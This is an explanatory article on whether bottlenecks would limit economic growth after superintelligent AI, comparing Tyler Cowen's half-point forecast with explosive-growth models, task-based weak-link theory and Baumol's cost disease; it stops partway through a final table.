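# Bottlenecks that could limit economic growth after superintelligent AI

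## The half-point forecast and the case for much faster growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in that value after inflation, measured for the whole economy or per person. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Even people who expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive work, disagree widely about how much AI will change that rate.

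Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects very capable AI to add about half a percentage point a year to US growth. Many people who build AI expect far more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has spoken of 30% or more.

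Much of the gap comes from different views about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a scarce input or step that total output needs and that AI does not make plentiful. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, gives the example of medicine. If AI multiplies the supply of good drug ideas by ten, the number of drugs that reach patients still depends on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them.

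### The forecast and its history

Cowen expects AI to raise annual US economic growth by about half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 2.5%. The shorthand "half a percent growth from AI" can also be read as a forecast that the whole economy will grow by less than 0.5% a year. In a 2026 episode of a podcast by the AI company Sana, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, the host, Joel Hellermark, spoke of a prediction of 0.5% growth. Cowen immediately clarified that the 0.5 was a boost to the normal growth rate.

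Total growth below 0.5% would mean that three quarters of the usual growth had disappeared while AI spread. Bottlenecks of the kind Cowen describes cannot cause that, because they limit only what AI adds to growth. The underlying rate could still fall for other reasons. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) thought a long slowdown quite plausible, because population growth is slowing and new ideas are getting harder to find. With Cowen's half-point added to that lower rate, total growth might be 1.5% instead of 2.5%. Applying the half-point to total GDP or to GDP per person makes little difference, as long as AI doesn't change population growth.

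Cowen first estimated the effect in August 2023, in a Bloomberg column that he excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The economic impact of AI*. His best guess was a boost of between a quarter and a half of a percentage point, and he stressed that it was a guess. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded at a conference in 2024 and released in January 2025, he gave the top of that range, "something like half a percentage point a year". In February 2025 he repeated the figure in his blog post on slow take-off and called it "very much a guess".

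His forecast has hardly changed since. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he said in a January 2026 interview that a full point was possible but kept half a point as his central case. The organisers' description of his keynote in New York that May, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), again has growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%.

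He told Patel that AI had progressed faster than he expected and that he saw more potential in it than a year earlier. He kept the same forecast because he does not think the quality of AI is what limits growth. He ends the February 2025 post by saying that none of his reasons depends on pessimism about AI models. In July 2026, speaking at Google DeepMind in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, he said he was completely willing to accept very powerful AI, but still expected human institutions to need far longer than a year or two to absorb it. He says he trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, and experts on diffusion (the spread of a technology from its invention to effective use) on how long that spread will take.

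A better AI model would therefore not change Cowen's mind. When Hellermark asked what would raise his estimate to two points or more, Cowen said he would update immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to integrate AI. He sees no logical barrier to this but thinks it very unlikely.

There is little evidence for the half-point figure. Cowen does not derive it from a model, and in the 2025 post he doubts that the standard growth models can give reliable answers about AI. The closest thing to a measurement is a precedent from 1995 to 1998, when, as he told Sana's host, better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point. The size of that increase depends on what one counts. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits the spread of broadband with about one point of extra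 US growth in the late 1990s. The precedent shows that half a point is achievable but sets no upper limit, as Cowen more or less concedes when he agrees that AI is a much better technology than the software of 1995. The claim that the boost will stay near half a point rests entirely on slow human adoption and use.

Half a point falls within the range of published estimates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates how much annual growth various economists expect AI to add. The lowest estimate is 0.07 points, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT. The highest are 18 points, in one scenario of full automation, and 30 points, in a simulation by the research group Epoch AI. Most of the low estimates assume that AI affects a small part of the economy. Acemoglu, for example, assumes it will affect 4.6% of all tasks within ten years.

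*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, found a similar pattern within a single model. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper attaches no probabilities to these scenarios. Cowen is unusual in accepting something like the AI of the high scenarios while expecting the growth of the low ones.

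### What the rates mean in levels

The effects of small differences in growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because growth compounds. The table shows how long an economy takes to double at various steady rates, and how many times its starting size it becomes.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 1.08 | 1.16 |
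| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.81 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.45 | 2.10 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | about 2,600 |

Under Cowen's forecast, the economy after 30 years would be 2.10 times its present size, about 16% larger than it would be without AI (1.81 times). If the forecast is misread as total growth of 0.5% a year, the economy would be only about 16% larger than it is today.

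Cowen's 2023 column started from US income per person of roughly $80,000, which would grow in fifty years to about $215,000 at 2% a year and about $275,000 at 2.5%. He told Patel that an extra half point sustained for 30 or 40 years would transform the entire world, though nobody would notice much in any single year. That is a generous description of the effect on GDP. An economy growing at 2.5% reaches in year 30 the size it would have reached in year 37 at 2%, so AI would have brought that level of GDP forward by about seven years. The transformation he has in mind must consist largely of benefits that growth rates measure poorly, as he says of cures for previously untreatable diseases.

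For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate that implies. Doubling incomes in that time sounds like a great deal, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. A tenfold increase takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its starting size. Growth would also need time to pick up, which raises the rates required later. If it stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6% a year for the remaining ten.

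The exercise is a useful check on casual talk of double-digit growth, and Moll and Imas, whose own rough baseline is 4 to 5% growth for the next 10 to 15 years, use it that way. But it doesn't settle anything by itself, because people judge which levels are believable from their experience of economies that grow by 2%, and the dispute is about whether AI will break with that experience. Making progress on that question also requires looking at the mechanism.

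### How machine labour could speed up growth

Patel used barbershops to illustrate the main objection to Cowen. A barbershop cannot easily become more productive today because barbers are scarce, he argued, but if AI can supply workers, every barbershop and restaurant could have a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that when one input becomes abundant, the other constraints limit output more and extra intelligence is worth less. Stating Patel's objection precisely, in terms of growth theory, shows which part of it Cowen's reply has to challenge.

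Today, adding machines does not by itself produce lasting growth. A country can save part of its output and spend it on machines, buildings and equipment, which economists call capital, but the number of workers does not rise just because output does. Davidson imagines adding machines to a fixed workforce. Eventually all the workers have their hands full, and another machine adds very little. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines with the same workers raises output by only 26%, while wear and tear doubles. At some point all new investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves.

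Now suppose that machines can do the workers' jobs as well. A new machine no longer waits for somebody to run it, since other machines do that. Doubling the machines doubles the effective workforce too, and so doubles output. Economists write this as

*Y* = *AK*

where *Y* is output in a year, *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the output that each unit of machines yields. If the economy saves a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year, the stock, and output with it, grows at the rate

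*g* = *sA* − *d*

The growth rate in this formula doesn't fall as *K* grows. With *A* equal to 1, saving of 20% and wear of 10%, growth is 0.2 − 0.1, or 10% a year, for as long as those numbers hold. The next table tracks two economies that save and wear out machines at these rates. Both start with output of 100, and their technology doesn't change.

| Year | Output with a fixed workforce | Output when machines also do the workers' jobs |
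|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 110 |
| 10 | 122 | 259 |
| 30 | 137 | 1,745 |

The first economy creeps towards a ceiling of 141. The second doubles about every seven years.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025, published 2026 in the *Annual Review of Economics*) treats this as the simplest case in its survey of growth models. Its equation, *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, still includes human workers, where *L* is the fixed number of people and *B* is their productivity. People produce as much as before, but their share of total output shrinks as machines multiply. If all output consists of machines, *A* is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth is rapid unless people save almost nothing or *A* is very low.

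That last proviso matters because *Y* = *AK* does not guarantee fast growth. With the same saving and wear as above, *A* = 2 gives growth of 30% a year, *A* = 1 gives 10%, and *A* = 0.6 gives 2%, no faster than today. Machine labour removes the ceiling on output, but the speed of growth still depends on how quickly machines produce enough to cover the cost of building more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to put realistic figures on that speed. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, which excludes quick recoveries from a crash. In their model, investment can buy ordinary capital or digital workers, and technology is again held fixed. Growth then passes 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is again the share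 of output saved.

They estimated the cost of a digital worker from the price of computing power. When they wrote, a dollar's worth of hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. A common estimate for the human brain is 3 × 10²² operations a year, so a digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is within the historical range for Western countries. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new AI workers lower the result only slightly.

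However, the result is sensitive to the cost. By the same formula, the economy would have to save 46% of its output if a digital worker cost $50,000, and all of it at $150,000. The $15,000 figure covers computing and electricity, assuming software as efficient as the brain. It excludes the robots an AI would need to replace builders, nurses or cooks, and superintelligent AI could exist without capable robots.

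Better technology would add a second loop. If *A* rises while machines multiply, the growth rate itself keeps climbing. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second. AI that automates research could raise *A*. The 30% in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation does not depend on *A* rising.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from history. He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. For most of the past 10,000 years labour was accumulable, because more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth sped up over that period. From about 1880 richer families in the leading economies had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI systems that substitute well for people would make labour accumulable again,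 because more output would mean more chips and robots. The records of ancient output are poor, and Davidson notes that many economists read the same history as a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. On that reading the past gives less reason to expect another acceleration, though it does not rule one out.

Davidson called explosive growth this century plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against confidence in that figure.

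### What has to be true for the argument to work

The formula *g* = *sA* − *d* shows what the fast-growth case assumes, since every proposed bottleneck either undermines the formula or lowers one of its terms.

The formula applies only if machines can replace people in nearly all the work needed for output. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, no quantity of one can replace the other. Trammell and Korinek note that for capital and labour it is at most about 1 today, and their rapid-growth results require AI to raise it above 1. Cowen denies that this will happen soon. He told Hellermark that he was describing a world without universal humanoid robots, in which people are still needed to do physical tasks, persuade other people, carry legal liability and deal with politics. If he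 is right, those tasks impose a ceiling, as the fixed workforce does in the table's first economy, but at a higher level.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind double-digit growth, one of which is that spending stays on the things that machines make. Buyers who have all the cheap software they want may instead put their next dollar into care, land or live performance. Overall growth would then depend on goods that AI has not made plentiful.

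For growth to be much faster, replacement also has to be quick. Suppose that handing work to machines eventually makes the economy ten times as large. Growth would average 16.6% a year if this took 15 years, 8% if it took 30, and 2.3% if it took a century. Slow adoption can therefore keep annual growth unremarkable even when the final gain in output is just as large.

Machines must also produce a lot relative to their cost, meaning *A* must be high. An AI system without electricity, a robot factory without a permit and a finished design that no manager has read all count as capital but produce nothing. Shortages of land or minerals also lower *A*, and a resource in fixed supply with no good substitute would eventually halt growth even with unlimited machine labour.

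The saving rate *s* depends on whether firms expect to sell what new machines would produce, which is another of Moll and Imas's assumptions. People might also save less as they grow richer, but Trammell and Korinek find that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Moll and Imas also worry that AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy economic value, which would mean a higher *d* in the formula.

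Moll and Imas's remaining assumption is that AI research greatly speeds up technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with them about whether very fast growth depends on this. Moll and Imas say double-digit growth requires all five assumptions, while the digital-worker calculation reaches 30% growth with technology held constant. Which side is right depends largely on whether a digital worker that can do a whole job, including its physical parts, costs closer to $15,000 or $150,000.

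Bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth and still be far too weak to make Cowen's forecast correct. The economy with *A* = 2 grows by 30% a year. If an obstacle reduced its machines' output by a quarter, growth would fall to 20%, still ten times today's rate. To hold growth to 2.5%, obstacles would have to cut the machines' potential output by more than two thirds for decades.

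## How tasks that AI cannot do limit total output

Growth theory has a precise version of Cowen's reply to Patel that extra intelligence is worth less when other inputs stay scarce. Economists call an essential task a weak link if its slow improvement limits total output, however well people or machines do everything else. Weak links give the clearest reason to think that AI could do all cognitive work and still add little to growth. The theory also shows what would have to be true for AI to add as little as half a percentage point.

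### From the O-ring to the whole economy

The idea became well known through the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Record cold at launch made the seals brittle and they leaked, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones recounts in an essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026). The shuttle would have been destroyed even if every other part had been flawless.

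Kremer described production in a similar way, by multiplying how well workers do each step. If a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products have no defects. If workers get one of the steps right only half the time, that share drops to 46%, and perfecting the other nine steps raises it only to 50%.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2019. Their model treats AI as the latest form of automation, which moves one task after another from people to machines. Growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, because the few tasks that are hard to improve limit total output. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and new ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a similar model to US data going back to 1950 and uses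 it to estimate the effects of AI.

Their economy produces its output by completing a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A new way of doing an old task counts as higher productivity at that task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. Total output is

*Y* = (Σ *αᵢYᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

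where *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, *αᵢ* is a weight for the task's importance, and Σ means adding up over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, here applies between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti set it below 1.

The formula is easiest to read when σ is 0.5, because both exponents then equal −1. With two tasks of equal weight it becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*Y*₁ + 0.5/*Y*₂)

The average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length follows the same rule. A traveller who covers the first leg instantly still needs the usual time for the second, so the average speed can at most double. Similarly, an economy that does 100 units of each of two tasks has an output of 100. Ten times as much of the first task raises output to 182, and even an infinite amount raises it only to 200, because doing more of the first task does not reduce what the second requires.

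The ceiling depends on σ. In the same two-task economy, it is 135 if σ is 0.3 and 800 if σ is 0.75, and it disappears if σ is 1. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works through a case where σ is 1, cognitive and physical work have equal weight, a fixed number of people do the physical work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Once computers do the cognitive work, his formula gives growth of about 10% a year, and about eighty more years pass before machines can do the physical work too. So tasks that AI cannot do keep growth low only if AI's output is also a poor replacement for them.

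### What infinitely productive AI would add

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would become if AI made some group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. The answer depends only on σ and the share *s* of GDP now spent on those tasks.

To derive it, raise both sides of the production function to the power (σ−1)/σ. The right-hand side is then a plain sum with one term per task. In competitive markets each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending, so the tasks that AI will take over account for *s* of it and the rest for 1 − *s*. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1, which means that a task's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. Writing *Y′* for output after automation, only the remaining tasks are left:

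*Y′*^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − *s*) × *Y*^((σ−1)/σ)

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives

*Y′*/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The gain would be 0.9% if σ is 0.3 and 6% if σ is 0.75.

Cognitive work is a much larger example, and automating all of it would be close to having superintelligent AI without capable robots. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that somebody could do remotely with a computer, so *s* is one third. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in all of that work raises GDP by about 19% (their March 2026 draft gives 18%). The next table shows the gain for three values of σ, and how much it adds to annual growth if spread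 evenly over 10 or 30 years in an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| σ | One-time gain in GDP | Points added per year over 10 years | Points added per year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 238% | 13.2 | 4.2 |

At σ = 0.3 over 30 years, AI adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, which is close to Cowen's figure. Cowen does not use this model, but under it his forecast is compatible with AI of unlimited ability at cognitive work. The model also supports his view that better AI would barely change the result. At this σ, doubling the output of cognitive work raises GDP by 14%, a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, and an infinite increase raises it by 19.0%.

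The match with Cowen's figure depends on every input, though. If the same gain arrives in 10 years, AI adds more than three times his half a percentage point to annual growth. The gain is also a one-time rise in the level of output, so once it is complete, AI adds nothing more to growth unless it can do more tasks.

The size of *s* is also debatable. In Jones's essay, according to Conversable Economist, replacing all cognitive labour also raises GDP by 19%, but there cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% for a share of one half only if σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, reports that value from his work with Tonetti. If σ stays at 0.3 and the share is one half, the gain is 35%, or about one percentage point a year over 30 years.

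Robots would raise *s* much further. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people do the other 5%. Even at σ = 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as large, which over 30 years is 4.5 extra percentage points of growth a year. A forecast of only half a point a year therefore depends on Cowen's assumption that most physical work will be done without AI.

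### The evidence for σ

Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does all the cognitive work, so every estimate of σ relies on indirect evidence. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a related quantity that economists have estimated many times. Among the studies they cite, Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 based on a meta-analysis, Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5.

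They treat these numbers as an upper limit on σ. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms can give machines some tasks that people used to do. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are, so σ must be lower than the measured figure. The argument is sound within their model, but the limit is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu use a different survey of the same elasticity, by Knoblach and colleagues, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US. The cognitive case would raise GDP by 39% if σ were 0.45, and make it about fifteen times as large if σ were 0.87.

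Computers provide another kind of evidence. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner, who still has to decide what to compute, is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They would expect this fall if σ is below 1, because an input that becomes abundant then earns a smaller share of income.

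The fall in computers' share is weak evidence of how far below 1 σ lies. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have divided their share by more than 200 for every tenfold rise in their output relative to GDP. The share actually fell by less than a third. In the model, this is because computers also took over new tasks, which pushed their share back up. These two large effects nearly cancelled, so the size of either can't be inferred from the small net fall.

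Jones and Tonetti's accounts of past growth give some support to a low value of σ. With σ at 0.5, the accounts imply that factors other than machines improving faster than people reduced the productivity of American business by at least 0.9% a year after 1950, which is hard to believe. At σ = 0.3, the figure is a more reasonable −0.1%. But both figures depend on how fast machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by having ChatGPT judge, task by task and decade by decade, what businesses had automated. If machines took over tasks half as fast as estimated, the result at σ = 0.5 is no longer hard to believe.

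The most relevant evidence for the cognitive case would compare kinds of work directly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use σ = 0.5 in their scenarios, a value they trace to Humlum's estimate of how well three broad groups of occupations replace one another. They note that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues that remote and other work replace each other easily. In its most conservative scenario, fully automating remote work doubles the economy. In the scenario its author finds more likely, the economy grows more than tenfold.

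The evidence seems to best support a σ below 1, mainly because cheap computing has had such a limited effect on total output. The case for 0.3 specifically is weak. Jones used both 0.3 and 0.5 in the same year, and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases AI's 30-year contribution from 0.6 to 1.4 points.

### Whether past values apply to AI

Even a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from past decades might not hold for AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the economy-wide elasticity lumps together all capital, from buildings to software, and so reveals little about how AI in particular replaces labour. The same technology can also replace workers in one firm and assist them in another, depending on how managers divide the work.

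*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour instead of assuming a fixed number. Training or fine-tuning a model for a task costs the same however often a firm uses it, so AI has its largest advantage in tasks that firms perform at large scale. How easily AI replaces labour therefore depends on the scale of use and the cost of training, both of which are changing quickly. This elasticity affects *s*, the share of work that AI takes over, and how long the takeover lasts. It is distinct from σ, which describes how tasks combine.

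Both sides rely on extrapolation, which is a problem because economists estimate σ from moderate changes in the mix of inputs, while in the cognitive case one input grows without limit. A company can replace some site visits with video calls, so the two will look like good substitutes in the data, but no number of calls will repair a roof. Even if the measured elasticity is above 1 near today's mix of work, a bottleneck could still appear when remote work is a thousand times as plentiful.

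Low estimates of growth could be too low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti model innovation as a single stock of ideas that improves tasks according to fixed patterns. In practice, the tasks that hold everything else back would be the most profitable to improve, so firms would direct research at them. Coey also doubts the assumption that people and machines can only replace each other within a task. Under that assumption, a better computer never makes a person more productive at a task the person still does, even though people often use AI for this purpose.

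This second objection is easy to quantify, because output after full cognitive automation is proportional to the output of the remaining tasks, whatever the value of σ. If AI helped people and machines do those tasks 20% more productively, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to 43%, and the contribution to annual growth over 30 years would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. Using AI to guide an electrician through an unfamiliar repair could therefore add more to growth than further improving the AI's mathematics.

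Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and expects that to happen by about 2030. This is partly right, because human tasks cannot limit output after machines take them over, and the pace of automation then matters more than any past estimate of σ. But Bayesian Investor also expects energy to become a limit instead, and the damage from an energy shortage would again depend on how well other inputs can replace energy.

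### What happens when displaced workers move

A larger gap in the formula is that it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, even though people whose work AI takes over could move into those tasks. In the cognitive case, it assumes that workers who now earn a third of GDP stop producing anything instead of taking up nursing, building or repair work. This is a reasonable way to isolate one effect, but it is unrealistic over the next 30 years.

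Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function and move the freed inputs to the tasks that AI cannot do. This multiplies the earlier result by a further 1/(1 − *s*), so that

*Y′*/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(1−σ))

When AI takes over a third of the economy, each remaining task gets 50% more input. At σ = 0.3, this raises the gain in output from 19% to 78%. Over 30 years, that adds 2.0 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.6. At σ = 0.5, the gain rises from 50% to 125%, which adds 2.8 points a year.

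Their version treats workers and machines as a single pool, which is too simple, because cognitive automation frees office workers but not trucks or hospital beds. Suppose instead that only the workers move, that they become as good at their new jobs as the people already there, and that the stock of machines stays the same. The number of workers on the remaining human tasks doubles, and at σ = 0.3 GDP rises by 48%, or 1.3 points a year over 30 years. Over 30 years, though, firms would also build equipment for the new workers. If they kept building until the return on new machines fell back to today's level, then even with σ at 0.3, GDP would be 2.7 times as large as without AI, which adds 3.4 points a year.

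Changing occupations is slow and costly in practice. Korinek and colleagues include this in their scenarios, where a software engineer may struggle to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. A gap that large would give cognitive workers a strong reason to retrain and students a strong reason to choose other careers.

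Such frictions could keep the gain small for several years. It would stay near 19% for 30 years only if most displaced workers, and the young people who would have followed them, found no productive work in that time. They might retire early, live on income from capital, or take jobs that add little to GDP. Without such a prolonged loss of productive work, weak links in physical work would limit AI's contribution to growth to perhaps one to three percentage points a year over 30 years, well above Cowen's half-point and far below explosive growth.

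### A limited gain can still arrive quickly

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that tasks beyond AI's reach may put a ceiling on output, but they argue that if the ceiling is high and the economy rises towards it quickly, growth will still be very fast until then. In their example, AI cheaply automates 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5, and the freed inputs move to the remaining 10%. Output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if that took a decade, and more than 30% if it took up to about 17 years.

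Moving inputs accounts for one of the two factors of ten in this effect. If inputs stayed where they were, output would rise tenfold, which over a decade is still growth of 26% a year. The example also assumes that AI automates far more than cognitive work. If a third of the economy were automated, σ were 0.3 and inputs could move freely, total growth would average about 8% a year over a decade. That would be the fastest decade of American growth since the Second World War, but well short of explosive growth.

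The two sides disagree most clearly about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu think that σ would have to be below about one third to prevent massive increases in output, and that such low values are probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold. The evidence on σ is too imprecise for either side to rule out the other's value.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their others, for two reasons that apply to the whole exercise. First, assuming infinite productivity exaggerates what AI could do soon. If AI added at most nine times the present input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Second, they had no good evidence on what fraction of tasks would remain too expensive to automate.

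Finally, they concede that the increase could take so many years that growth is not explosive in any of them. The static formula cannot be used to check this, because it does not include time.

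## How spending shifts toward sectors that improve slowly

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how work that improves slowly can hold back growth a little more each year. His best-known example is the string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece by Beethoven as they did in 1800, while factory workers now make many times more in an hour. Sectors with slow productivity growth become more expensive and take a rising share of spending, which economists call cost disease. Cowen gave this as his first reason when Patel asked why AI would not bring growth of 20% or more.

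### How cost disease lowers total growth

When factory workers produce more per hour, competition between employers raises their pay. Orchestras then have to pay musicians more too, or the musicians will eventually look for other work. The musicians play no more concerts than before, so each concert costs more, while manufactured goods become cheaper by comparison.

The effect on spending depends on how willing buyers are to replace one kind of purchase with another. If they were happy to replace concerts with gadgets, spending would move to gadgets and the slow sector would shrink. But buyers are unwilling to make that trade for many services. For example, a family that saves money on a television doesn't skip a hospital visit to buy a second one. When the elasticity of substitution between two kinds of purchase is below 1, the one that becomes relatively more expensive takes a growing share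 of spending. Rising incomes can add to this shift, because richer people tend to spend a larger share of their money on services such as health care.

If the number of workers is constant, total growth is the average of each sector's productivity growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose productivity keeps rising by 2% a year in half of the economy, and AI raises the rate to 10% in the other half. Total growth is then 6% in the first year. The next table shows this economy over 60 years, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two sectors' products.

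| Year | Price of slow-sector output relative to fast-sector output | Slow sector's share of spending | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 59% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 68% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 9.6 | 76% | 3.9% |
| 60 | 93 | 91% | 2.8% |

Productivity in the fast sector continues to rise by 10% a year, but the sector's share of spending keeps shrinking, so total growth falls toward 2%.

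Growth falls slowly, though, averaging 4.9% over the first 30 years, almost three points more than without AI. With an elasticity of 0.3, it still averages 4.5%. Even in year 60, AI adds more than Cowen's half-point. Cost disease is a much better argument against explosive growth. If half the economy really stayed at 2%, then under the weak-link formula with workers free to move, growth over 30 years could average at most 6.8%, even if the other half became infinitely productive.

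Computing is the standard historical case. Jones explains that its share of US income has stayed at a few percent because falling prices outweighed the spread of computers. Transistors per user have risen a hundred-million-fold since the early 1970s, or about 41% a year. Growth at that rate would have added about 20 percentage points a year to total growth if computing had made up half of all spending, but less than two at a share of 4%. The contribution would be smaller still because useful computing has grown more slowly than the number of transistors.

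AI might be an exception to this pattern if it takes over work that computers never did. Its share of spending could then rise even as its price fell. That would require the large service sectors to use AI for much of their work, which is the part Cowen doubts most.

### How large the slow sectors are

Cowen told Patel that, at a guess, government consumption is about 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20%, and education 6 to 7%. He had no number for nonprofit organisations but thought the four together made up half. He expects these institutions to use AI badly because of how organisations work, and thinks it would take about 30 years for better users of AI to replace them.

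Official figures are close to most of these guesses. Government consumption and investment came to about 17% of US GDP in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services put health spending at 18%, and the OECD puts education at about 6%. The three shares add up to 41%.

However, that sum counts some spending twice. Government consumption already includes public schools and state universities, worth about 4% of GDP, and public health providers such as veterans' hospitals, worth perhaps another 1%. Spending by Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, isn't counted twice, because the national accounts treat their payments to doctors and hospitals as household consumption. Nonprofits produce 5 to 6% of GDP, but most of that comes from hospitals and universities, which the health and education figures already include. Other nonprofits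 add one or two percentage points. Without double counting, Cowen's sectors make up roughly 37% of GDP.

In the later interview with Sana, he said "at least 40%", perhaps 50%, for a shorter list. The list included government and nonprofits, but only "a lot of" higher education and the worst parts of health care. It must come to less than 37%.

Counting only the value added inside these sectors gives a smaller share still, because much of what hospitals and governments spend goes on drugs, scanners, software and weapons made by private firms outside them. By this measure, government accounts for about 11% of GDP, health care and social assistance for 8%, and private education for 1%. But slow hospital management can still limit the benefit of a cheap scanner, so the true drag on growth probably lies between what the two measures imply.

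Some sectors that Cowen doesn't list also improve slowly, including housing, construction and restaurants. In *Old workers, young machines*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Rees (2026) finds that AI and robots can replace jobs most easily in industries such as finance, and less easily in health care and agriculture, which employ many people and have older workforces.

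The next table shows how fast the rest of the economy would have to grow to reach various overall growth rates if the slow sectors kept growing at 2%. It uses today's shares of spending, so it holds only until those shares change.

| Slow sectors' share of GDP | Growth needed elsewhere for 2.5% in total | For 5% | For 10% | For 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 5.8% | 12% | 37% |
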